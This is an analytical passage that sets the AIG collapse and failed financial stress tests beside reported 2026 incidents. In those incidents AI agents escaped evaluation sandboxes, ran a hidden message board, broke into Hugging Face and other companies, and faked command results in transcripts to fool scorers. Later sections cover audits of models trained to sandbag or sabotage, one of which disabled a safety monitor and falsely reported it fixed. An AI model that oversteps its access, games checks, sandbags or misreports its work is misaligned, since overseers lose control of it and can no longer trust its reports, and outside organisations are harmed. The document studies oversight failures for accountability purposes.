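| Sherwood Funding | 60 | 90 | 100 |

Goldman had an interest in low prices because they entitled it to more cash, and other dealers' prices were usually higher. But all the dealers' prices were well below the value AIG's model produced. A security as safe as an AAA rating implied should be worth nearly its full value in ordinary times. A price of 85 or 90 cents on the dollar gave AIG reason to worry, because it meant that either the market expected far larger losses than the rating implied or buyers wanted a very large discount for the risk and trouble of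 owning the security.

A rating or a model value can go unchallenged for years because nobody has to trade on it, but these prices forced a decision. AIG could have tested Goldman's figures by offering to buy the CDOs at those prices. If the CDOs were really worth 100, buying at 90 would have been a bargain. Forster said on July 30 that AIG would not buy because the price might fall further, and buying at 90 would oblige the unit to value its own swaps on the same basis. "We can't mark any of our positions", he said, "and obviously that's what saves us". AIG was protecting its reported profits by avoiding evidence about what its contracts were worth.

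AIG's managers learned of the possible losses from the cash calls, long before shareholders did. Joseph St. Denis, the unit's vice-president for accounting policy, resigned in October 2007. According to ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral*, the head of the unit, Joseph Cassano, had kept St. Denis out of the valuation because he feared St. Denis would "pollute the process". On November 29 AIG's auditor, PwC, told the managers that they had to understand what Goldman's demands implied. Cassano said that Goldman's prices could cost the company $5 billion for the quarter, and the chief executive replied that this would wipe out its profit.

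Six days later Cassano told investors that the estimated loss was $1.5 billion. He did not disclose that one method behind this figure subtracted $3.6 billion for a supposed difference between the value of the swaps and the price of the bonds. Without this adjustment, the estimate would have been $5.1 billion. Notes in the commission's *AIG Statement Summary* (2010) record Cassano saying in November that this difference still needed to be quantified. In February 2008 AIG announced that PwC had found a material weakness in how it valued the swaps.

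Goldman was also insuring itself against AIG's failure. It bought $100 million of protection on the day of its first demand and had $3.2 billion by the following May. At the end of July 2008, demands from all of AIG's customers totaled $19.3 billion, of which AIG had paid $14.4 billion. In September the Federal Reserve rescued AIG with an $85 billion loan.

AIG's defenders reasonably object that, as Truthout's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* notes, so few mortgage securities were trading by July 2007 that nobody could be sure of their market value. They argue that Goldman's low estimates drained AIG of cash and helped cause the failure that Goldman was insuring against. Prices can fall too far, as those of AAA subprime tranches did in 2008.

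But mortgage CDOs later suffered heavy losses, even in their senior AAA tranches. AIG had insured the top layer and had mostly stopped insuring new deals before the worst ones, so its losses could have been smaller. Outside prices did not support AIG's position either. When the two firms agreed in June 2008 to use third-party prices, AIG had to pay about $485 million more. Even if AIG had been right about what the CDOs would eventually pay, it had promised to hand over cash whenever their price fell, and it did not have enough.

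### Employees, reporters and regulators

St. Denis was one of several insiders who noticed something wrong. Darcy Parmer, a fraud analyst at Wells Fargo, told the inquiry commission that the bank funded at least half of the loans that Parmer had flagged as fraudulent. Three economists have examined how often such people are the ones who bring a problem to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and worked out who had first revealed each one. The shares differ slightly from those in their 2007 draft:

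| Who revealed the fraud | 2007 draft | 2009 version |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 16% | 13% |
| News media | 14% | 13% |
| Auditors | 14% | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 6% | 7% |

Short sellers, stock analysts and others account for the rest. The people whose job was to look for fraud found a minority of it overall. The 2007 draft puts their share at 35% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened auditing rules, and slightly above half afterwards.

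Access explains part of this pattern, because employees see what happens inside the company, but incentives explain more. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government collect part of the money recovered, which makes such rewards common in health care. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards produced more frivolous lawsuits. Most whistleblowers had good reason to keep quiet, since 82% of the employees the researchers could name said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

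These figures cover only frauds that became public, so they exclude employees who spoke up without result, such as St. Denis and Parmer. The same three economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. The study is also limited to fraud, which somebody has to conceal, whereas much of the risk in mortgage securities came from mistaken assumptions about house prices and correlation. Employees who shared those assumptions saw nothing to report.

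### Two stress tests

A stress test can examine such assumptions directly. It estimates what an institution would lose in a specified bad scenario, under the conditions that a default probability leaves out. American regulators ran two well-known stress tests in the same decade, with opposite results.

The earlier test covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. A 1992 law required their regulator to calculate whether each had enough capital to survive ten years of severe losses. The regulator had to base the scenario on the worst regional mortgage losses on record, which came from four southern states in the 1980s. It also had to publish the model in enough detail for outsiders to run it. The regulator completed the rule in 2001, and in the summer of 2008 it still classified both companies as adequately capitalised. The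 government took control of them that September and eventually put in about $187 billion.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), W. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found two main faults in the model. The house-price scenario was not severe enough, and the regulator never re-estimated the model while the rule was in force, so the equations still described the borrowers of the 1990s after lenders had moved to riskier loans. Either fault alone made the expected losses far too small.

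Anyone could check the published model, but outsiders couldn't change it, and the regulator could do so only through formal rule-making. The two companies also knew exactly which loans the model treated as safe. A public test left unchanged for years has the same weakness as the rating agencies' software, which banks could rerun until a deal passed.

In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest American banks against a scenario written for the test, in which house prices fell by 22% in 2009 and a further 7% in 2010. In May they published each bank's results. The group would lose about $600 billion over two years in this scenario, and ten banks needed a total of $75 billion in new capital. Those banks had six months to raise it, and the Treasury promised to supply whatever private investors would not.

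In a 2010 study of bank share prices around the announcements, Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that investors had already largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. The shares of banks with unexpectedly large gaps fell. The test therefore gave investors new information, but its greater advantage was probably that somebody had to act on the result. The test did not remove the bad loans and securities from the banks. As the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) pointed out that August, the Treasury had not used its rescue programme to buy any, and the new capital had only given the banks room to absorb the losses.

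Luck also helped the 2009 test. Unemployment averaged 9.3% that year, worse than the 8.9% in the adverse scenario, but house prices fell much less than the 22% it assumed. If they had fallen further, the test might now be remembered as a failure, like the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

The Federal Reserve kept most details of its later models secret, partly to stop banks from tailoring their holdings to them. In October 2025 it proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on them and on each year's scenarios. Outsiders could then find mistakes sooner, but publication would also bring back the risk that banks will adapt to the test. The earlier failure suggests that frequent revision matters at least as much as secrecy.

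### What the new rules require

After the crisis, Congress and the SEC tried to give investors access to the kind of information Clayton had collected. Since 2015, issuers and underwriters of rated asset-backed securities have had to publish the findings of any outside firm they hire to inspect the loans. Since late 2016, issuers who register a mortgage security for public sale have had to publish standardised data on every loan in it.

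The second rule has applied to few sales because issuers can avoid it by selling privately to large institutions. Almost all issuers of mortgage securities without government backing have done so for more than a decade, which shows that a disclosure rule can fail even if everyone obeys it. In September 2025 the SEC asked for comments on whether its requirements were keeping these issuers out of the public market.

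The best evidence that reporting loan data can change how banks lend comes from Europe. In 2013 the European Central Bank began to require loan-level reports on the asset-backed securities that banks used as collateral when borrowing from it. Aytekin Ertan, Maria Loumioti and Regina Wittenberg-Moerman reported in 2017 that loans made under this requirement were less likely to default and led to smaller losses when they did. The banks seem to have become more careful once others could see their lending. But the study covers a few years of economic recovery and does not show whether the data would expose a risk that appears only in a crisis.

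In 2011, regulators also issued guidance on "model risk", the danger of bad decisions based on a model's output. They asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough standing to force changes. But the guidance did not guarantee a real challenge, and less than a year later JPMorgan's review group approved the faulty risk model of its investment office.

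In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps the idea of effective challenge and asks banks to consider whether several models could fail together because they share assumptions or data. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. There is no evidence yet of its effects.

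The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses AI agents has to decide for itself how to check them as part of its general risk management.

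## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face detected the break-in but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI had detailed records of its agents' actions, and some of its staff had seen warning signs since May, but the company did not connect them with the break-in until July 20. OpenAI's announcement the next day prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that Claude models had been breaking into other organisations' systems since at least April, and later found a case from January.

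As with the mortgage securities, somebody had the information well before it reached the people who needed it. The AI incidents did much less harm and are easier to reconstruct because most of the transcripts survive.

### The warnings at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known security flaw into a working attack on a test program. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible.

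The sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on it, at first to ask for missing files. The notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned, and by May 26 agents had also used the service to reach the internet. People at OpenAI noticed parts of this several times:

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
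|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team observed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | The shared service failed under the agents' activity. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known routes |
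| July 7 | No new warning | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run | Responders investigated and stopped the evaluation |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They contacted Hugging Face |

On July 8, a day after the restart, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board by a different method. Two days later they found access credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. On July 11 agents got into the company's systems. Most of them were working on tasks that could not be solved honestly. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model has ever solved.

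### What did not reach the leaders

By June 27, responders at OpenAI knew that agents in supposedly isolated sandboxes were communicating. Yet when the service failed a week later, the message board and the significance of the communication were, in OpenAI's words, "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The people who decided whether to restart therefore did not know what the communication meant.

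The setting may explain part of this. Models in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an alert that an agent was scanning a network could have seemed routine. The same alert from an accounting system would have been alarming. OpenAI also observes that such behaviour does not fit easily into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team would ask whether an intruder was in the network, while researchers who study model behaviour would ask why separate agents were looking for one another.

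The leaders treated the outage as a software fault, which fits this explanation. OpenAI removed the credential that the sandboxes shared, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to the service's developer. These repairs were sensible, but they didn't change the agents' habits. The research model that did most of the damage had been trained while the message board and internet access were available, and its agents soon found another way to leave notes. Somebody who knew about all three warnings would have had reason to ask why agents kept finding holes, as well as whether the latest one was closed.

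Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated the early warnings as the main news in OpenAI's report, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. But it is easier to tell which alerts mattered in hindsight, and OpenAI has not said how many similar ones its staff handled in those months. Letting the run continue after the June 27 alert was a routine decision if that alert was one of 500 like it, but is much harder to defend if it was one of five. Either way, pausing a test is a minor disruption compared with a break-in at another company, so it would have been reasonable to pause on fairly weak evidence.

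### How Hugging Face ranked its alerts

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits AI triage with discovering the break-in. A language model had picked several signals out of the everyday noise, and together they pointed to an intrusion. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27.

The triage was difficult because most of the intruder's actions led nowhere. Investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions, of which only 56, or 0.3%, took data out. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that the successful path "was hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failed ones.

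The alert was then ranked too low. Hatagale writes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the system had combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team, which lost the company time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* agrees about the severity but reports that nothing connected the signals while the attack was running. Hugging Face's own disclosure supports Hatagale, reporting that correlating the signals revealed the intrusion. Both accounts could be true if the signals were connected late.

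The low rank did more harm because the agents were busiest on a weekend, taking 7,677 actions on Saturday, July 11. They first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server early that morning. Their last action came about 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off their access. The severity level was the only part of the alert that could have brought staff who were at home back to work. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a high-severity alert reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

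Once people were investigating, AI helped them. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack records because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed the events in hours instead of days. According to noze, a plain search of the logs would have misled the investigators because it recovered only the quarter of the stolen secrets that the agents had not disguised.

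### How OpenAI found that the intruder was its own

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI read the news and contacted the company as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intruder had reached its data.

Two days later, an alert about a separate problem led OpenAI to the answer. Agents had gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though this activity had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20 so that it could cancel the credentials.

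Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own intruder. Its records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI realised during this exchange that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face had the intruder's traces but could not tell whose they were, and OpenAI had its agents' transcripts but had not yet found the break-in in them. The public disclosure of July 16 was probably not necessary for the match, because OpenAI would have contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials anyway. Publication mattered more afterwards, when OpenAI's own announcement gave its competitors a reason to check their tests.

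### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding signs that some models had been able to reach the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

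The review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them accounted for the three incidents. In each run, Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data.
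- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, before the repository's security system removed it.
- In one run, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It had not yet managed to reach the third. Anthropic and Irregular had also missed the problem, although the transcripts contained explicit evidence of it. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning in all four of its runs that the system was real. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but then reasoned its way out of that concern. Anthropic had full records of these runs, the oldest for nearly four months, before anyone looked for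 the problem.

Reading a random sample would almost certainly have missed it. The chance that a sample of 1,000 runs includes at least one of the six is

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4.2%

| Runs read at random | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including the Mythos 5 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 7% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 39% |

One person would need about 2,300 eight-hour days to read 55,400 transcripts at 20 minutes each, and these runs were unusually long, with 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. Finding no bad runs in a sample of 1,000 would have given little reassurance, because by the rule of three the whole collection could still have contained about 420 of them.

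Anthropic found the six runs within two days because OpenAI's announcement had told it what to look for, which was a model reaching the internet from a test that should have been sealed. The transcripts were complete, but the runs had gone unnoticed because nobody had checked for this before.

### The transcripts that the search missed

Anthropic had used AI agents to speed up its search for runs in which Claude might have had internet access. It disclosed in a later assessment that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

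This incident was not among the 141,006 runs, so even a perfect review of them would have missed it. The figure covered only the runs the search had found, but it looked like a count of all the runs at risk, so readers of the July announcement could not have known that anything was missing. Comparing the runs found with an independent list, such as the records of the system that launches the tests, might have exposed the gap.

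Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but small test. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each serious incident, independently of the others, would still catch all four about 5% of the time, so this result does not rule out a search that misses half of such incidents. The people who designed the search also knew what the four incidents looked like, and a different kind of incident might be harder to catch. When Claude is the reviewer, it may also overlook the same things it overlooked as an agent, since copies of a model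 tend to share errors.

The list also omits a separate incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet assessed that incident.

### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In its July announcement, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. Anthropic's reason was that Claude had regularly written that the internet it could see was simulated. If Claude believed this, it had attacked real companies by mistake.

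The later assessment withdrew this explanation. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time without the preceding context, were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system.

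Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the company should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A separate set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

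The July 30 announcement therefore left out some incidents and gave an explanation that later proved wrong. Waiting for a full investigation would have avoided both errors, but three organisations did not know that they had intruders to deal with. Publishing early was the better choice, provided that the company later published corrections, which it did.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examine its incident at its offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of them were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol,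 a publicly available model.

OpenAI's report describes agents trying to cheat by finding the answers to their tasks, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the required answer, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject the answer. OpenAI's scorer apparently didn't read them, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

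The terms of the visit limited what METR could establish. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' conduct. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The account of who received which warning and what the leaders did not know therefore comes only from OpenAI.

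METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. METR also admits that its staff knew harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by the conclusions.

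The team's material improved with each visit. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched more broadly, and the total rose to about 1,300. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

The researchers used the board to check the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it, since many had small pieces missing. Anthropic's first search lacked this kind of check against a separate record. Such a check can reveal a large gap but not a single missing agent. Even if all 100 messages had matched, up to about 3% of the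 activity could have come from agents outside the collection.

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team gave the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When one of the agents under study used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

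GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators were relying on one of the suspects to read the evidence. METR lists this among the things it could not settle:

| What METR could not rule out | Why |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol lied or deliberately misled the team in its analysis | The team noticed no lies but is not confident that it would have |
| Agents falsified more of their transcripts than the team found | The known cases were small and obvious, and subtler ones would be harder to detect |
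| Agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it | They had gained administrator control by July 19, and OpenAI made the copy on July 20 |
| A small part of the activity came from other models | The team had records only for the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |

The falsified transcripts are the most troubling of these, because a complete record is one of the few advantages that people overseeing AI have over mortgage investors. METR found that at least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained results that an agent had faked by appearing to run one command while running another. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI was referring to different attempts or different logs. METR notes that the preparations for each fake were still visible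 in the transcript, so a careful reader could tell that something was wrong.

The investigation took the size of the message board and the dates of the messages from stored files, which anyone with access could check. Its findings about the agents' motives and the importance of particular agents depend much more on how GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted millions of words of reasoning. METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people could investigate by hand, but it could not have covered the material in the time it had without AI.

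### How long each incident stayed hidden

The delays below run from the first recorded signal, or from the incident itself where its date is the best available starting point.

| Incident | First signal | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave their sandboxes and attack Hugging Face | A team at OpenAI observed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May | An alert about other activity, then the matching of stolen credentials with Hugging Face | About eight weeks from the first observation, nine days from the break-in |
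| The same attack, as Hugging Face saw it | Security alerts that AI triage ranked too low | The combination of several alerts | At most about two and a half days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | The model wrote that the target was real | Anthropic's review, prompted by OpenAI's announcement | Up to nearly four months |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | The repository's security system removed it after about an hour | The same review | Up to nearly four months |
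| An internal Claude model breaks into a company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped | The same review | Up to nearly four months |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | The model was unable to abort its task | The gathering of records for METR | About seven months |

Anthropic gives April as the date of the earliest of its first three incidents, so the delay for the other two may be shorter. In every case, a signal appeared soon after the agent's first unusual action, or even before the harm. The attacked company that was monitoring its own systems found the intruder much faster than the companies running the agents did, but the victims of Claude's attacks show that this is not a general rule.

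All of these were near misses. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and the worst known loss in Anthropic's cases was the database of several hundred rows. A near miss is useful evidence because it reveals a weakness while doing little harm, but it does not show how well the same checks would work against an agent trying to do serious damage.

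The agents' narrow aims limited the harm at least as much as oversight did. Hatagale reports that the agents inside Hugging Face issued destructive cloud commands only in a test mode that changes nothing. Many stopped on July 12 because their runs had ended, a day before Hugging Face cut off access. The internal Claude model that recognised that its target was a real company apparently withdrew by chance, since it continued the attack most of the time when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same transcript.

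## What audits and disclosure rules for AI can reveal

METR's investigators read more of OpenAI's raw records than outsiders usually can, but they could not say how much they had missed. Most checks on AI companies have the same problem. Before relying on an audit, system card or incident report, a principal should know whether its authors saw the raw records, whether they depended on the company, and whether anyone has tested their method on a model with a known hidden fault. Without such a test, nobody knows how often the method fails.

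### Audits of models with a planted flaw

Researchers can test an audit by training a flaw into a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the mistakes of the automatic scorers that developers use in training, and to hide this aim. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that scorers gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

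Three of the four teams that investigated had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts and examined the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

A replica of the model was also hard to expose through conversation, which suggests the first failure wasn't just bad luck. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried two tricks that had sometimes worked on the original. One was having the model write the user's next message. Both almost always failed on the replica, although its internal activity contained traces of the flaw.

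In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the original model to an AI auditor with a full set of tools. The auditor found the model's aim in only 13% of runs and tended to get stuck on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect models that hide their abilities during evaluations, which is called sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained two to imitate a weaker model's mistakes unless the input contained a secret password. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, one of these two answered 8 without the password and 11, the correct answer, with it. The other three models did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd habits,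 such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors.

The auditing team had the models' weights and 160 working hours. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three sound models and concluded that one of the two sandbaggers was the only model fit for release. Probes of the models' internal activity had pointed to deception in that sandbagger, but the probes also gave false alarms, and the team did not rely on them.

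The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out the hidden ability of the sandbagger they had missed. They also correctly cleared one sound model, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger. They finished with two of the five models right. Taylor and colleagues later found that more time for training would probably have exposed the second sandbagger too.

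Anthropic's auditors did better with an easier problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of Claude trained to sabotage the company's work but not to resist discovery. When staff asked one of them to repair a crashing safety monitor, it disabled the monitor's detection functions and reported that the service was fixed. An AI auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and each of two harmless ones. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

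The AI auditor's overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage, but the auditor lost that evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into one report. Average scores did not reveal the other two either. The researcher caught them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The discrimination ratio makes these audits easier to compare. A ratio of 1 is no better than chance.

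| Audit | Sound models passed | Flawed models passed | Discrimination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, without training | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, AI report alone | at most 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | at most 1.5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, with a researcher | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | too few models to calculate |

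With so few models, these ratios are very rough. Someone guessing at random would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, and an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The auditor also worked for Anthropic, so the exercise tested the company's method but not whether an auditor would be willing to report bad news.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that used only AI auditors. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to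 write many varied prompts. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment did not measure false alarms.

Summaries of earlier test conversations made the auditor slightly worse overall, with a success rate of 30.9%. After reading them, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and many of its questions pursued ideas from the summaries. It identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries. The summaries helped it identify models that deferred to mistaken users, which it did in 41 runs instead of 17. The summarized conversations mostly covered a narrow range of high-stakes scenarios, so better-chosen conversations might have helped more.

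### Why a clean report is weaker evidence

Suppose that 10% of models have a serious hidden flaw. One company's auditors catch 90% of such flaws and another's catch 20%, and neither team raises false alarms. Most of the time, both companies will get a clean report. After a clean report, the chance that the model is flawed is 1.1% at the first company and 8.2% at the second. The two reports could be identical, so a reader also needs to know what share of real flaws each team catches. Auditors can estimate this by having someone plant flaws in models and counting how many the team finds.

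A success rate measured on planted flaws applies only to similar flaws. In *AuditBench*, the average rate ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how the researchers had trained the behaviours into the models and taught the models to conceal them. Natural flaws could be harder to find, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave recognisable traces, or easier, because nobody designed them to fool an auditor.

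### The proposal for frontier AI audits

The planted-flaw audits examined individual models, but the risk a company poses also depends on its security, its staff and the models it doesn't sell. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to examine the whole company. They warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors approve the best-known product and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

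An internal research model with the usual safeguards switched off did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software of its public coding product reduced models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate. An accurate audit of that product could therefore have missed the danger from the internal model.

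The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | Duration | What auditors would see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and selected documents | Deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
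| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, tests of the computer chips and unannounced inspections, as well as everything in level 3 | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all leading AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

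The levels describe auditors' access and effort, which are easier to specify than success. Level 2 includes investigating sandbagging, but Taylor and colleagues' auditors misjudged most of the models even with access to their weights. The proposal would also track whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This is useful, but auditors who share a blind spot will agree on the wrong conclusion. Recording how auditors at each level perform on planted flaws would make the levels more informative.

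Much of the proposal comes from financial auditing. A system card would be the equivalent of a company's financial statements, which the company writes and an outsider checks, and safety and security measures would be the equivalent of internal financial controls. The proposal also recommends a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

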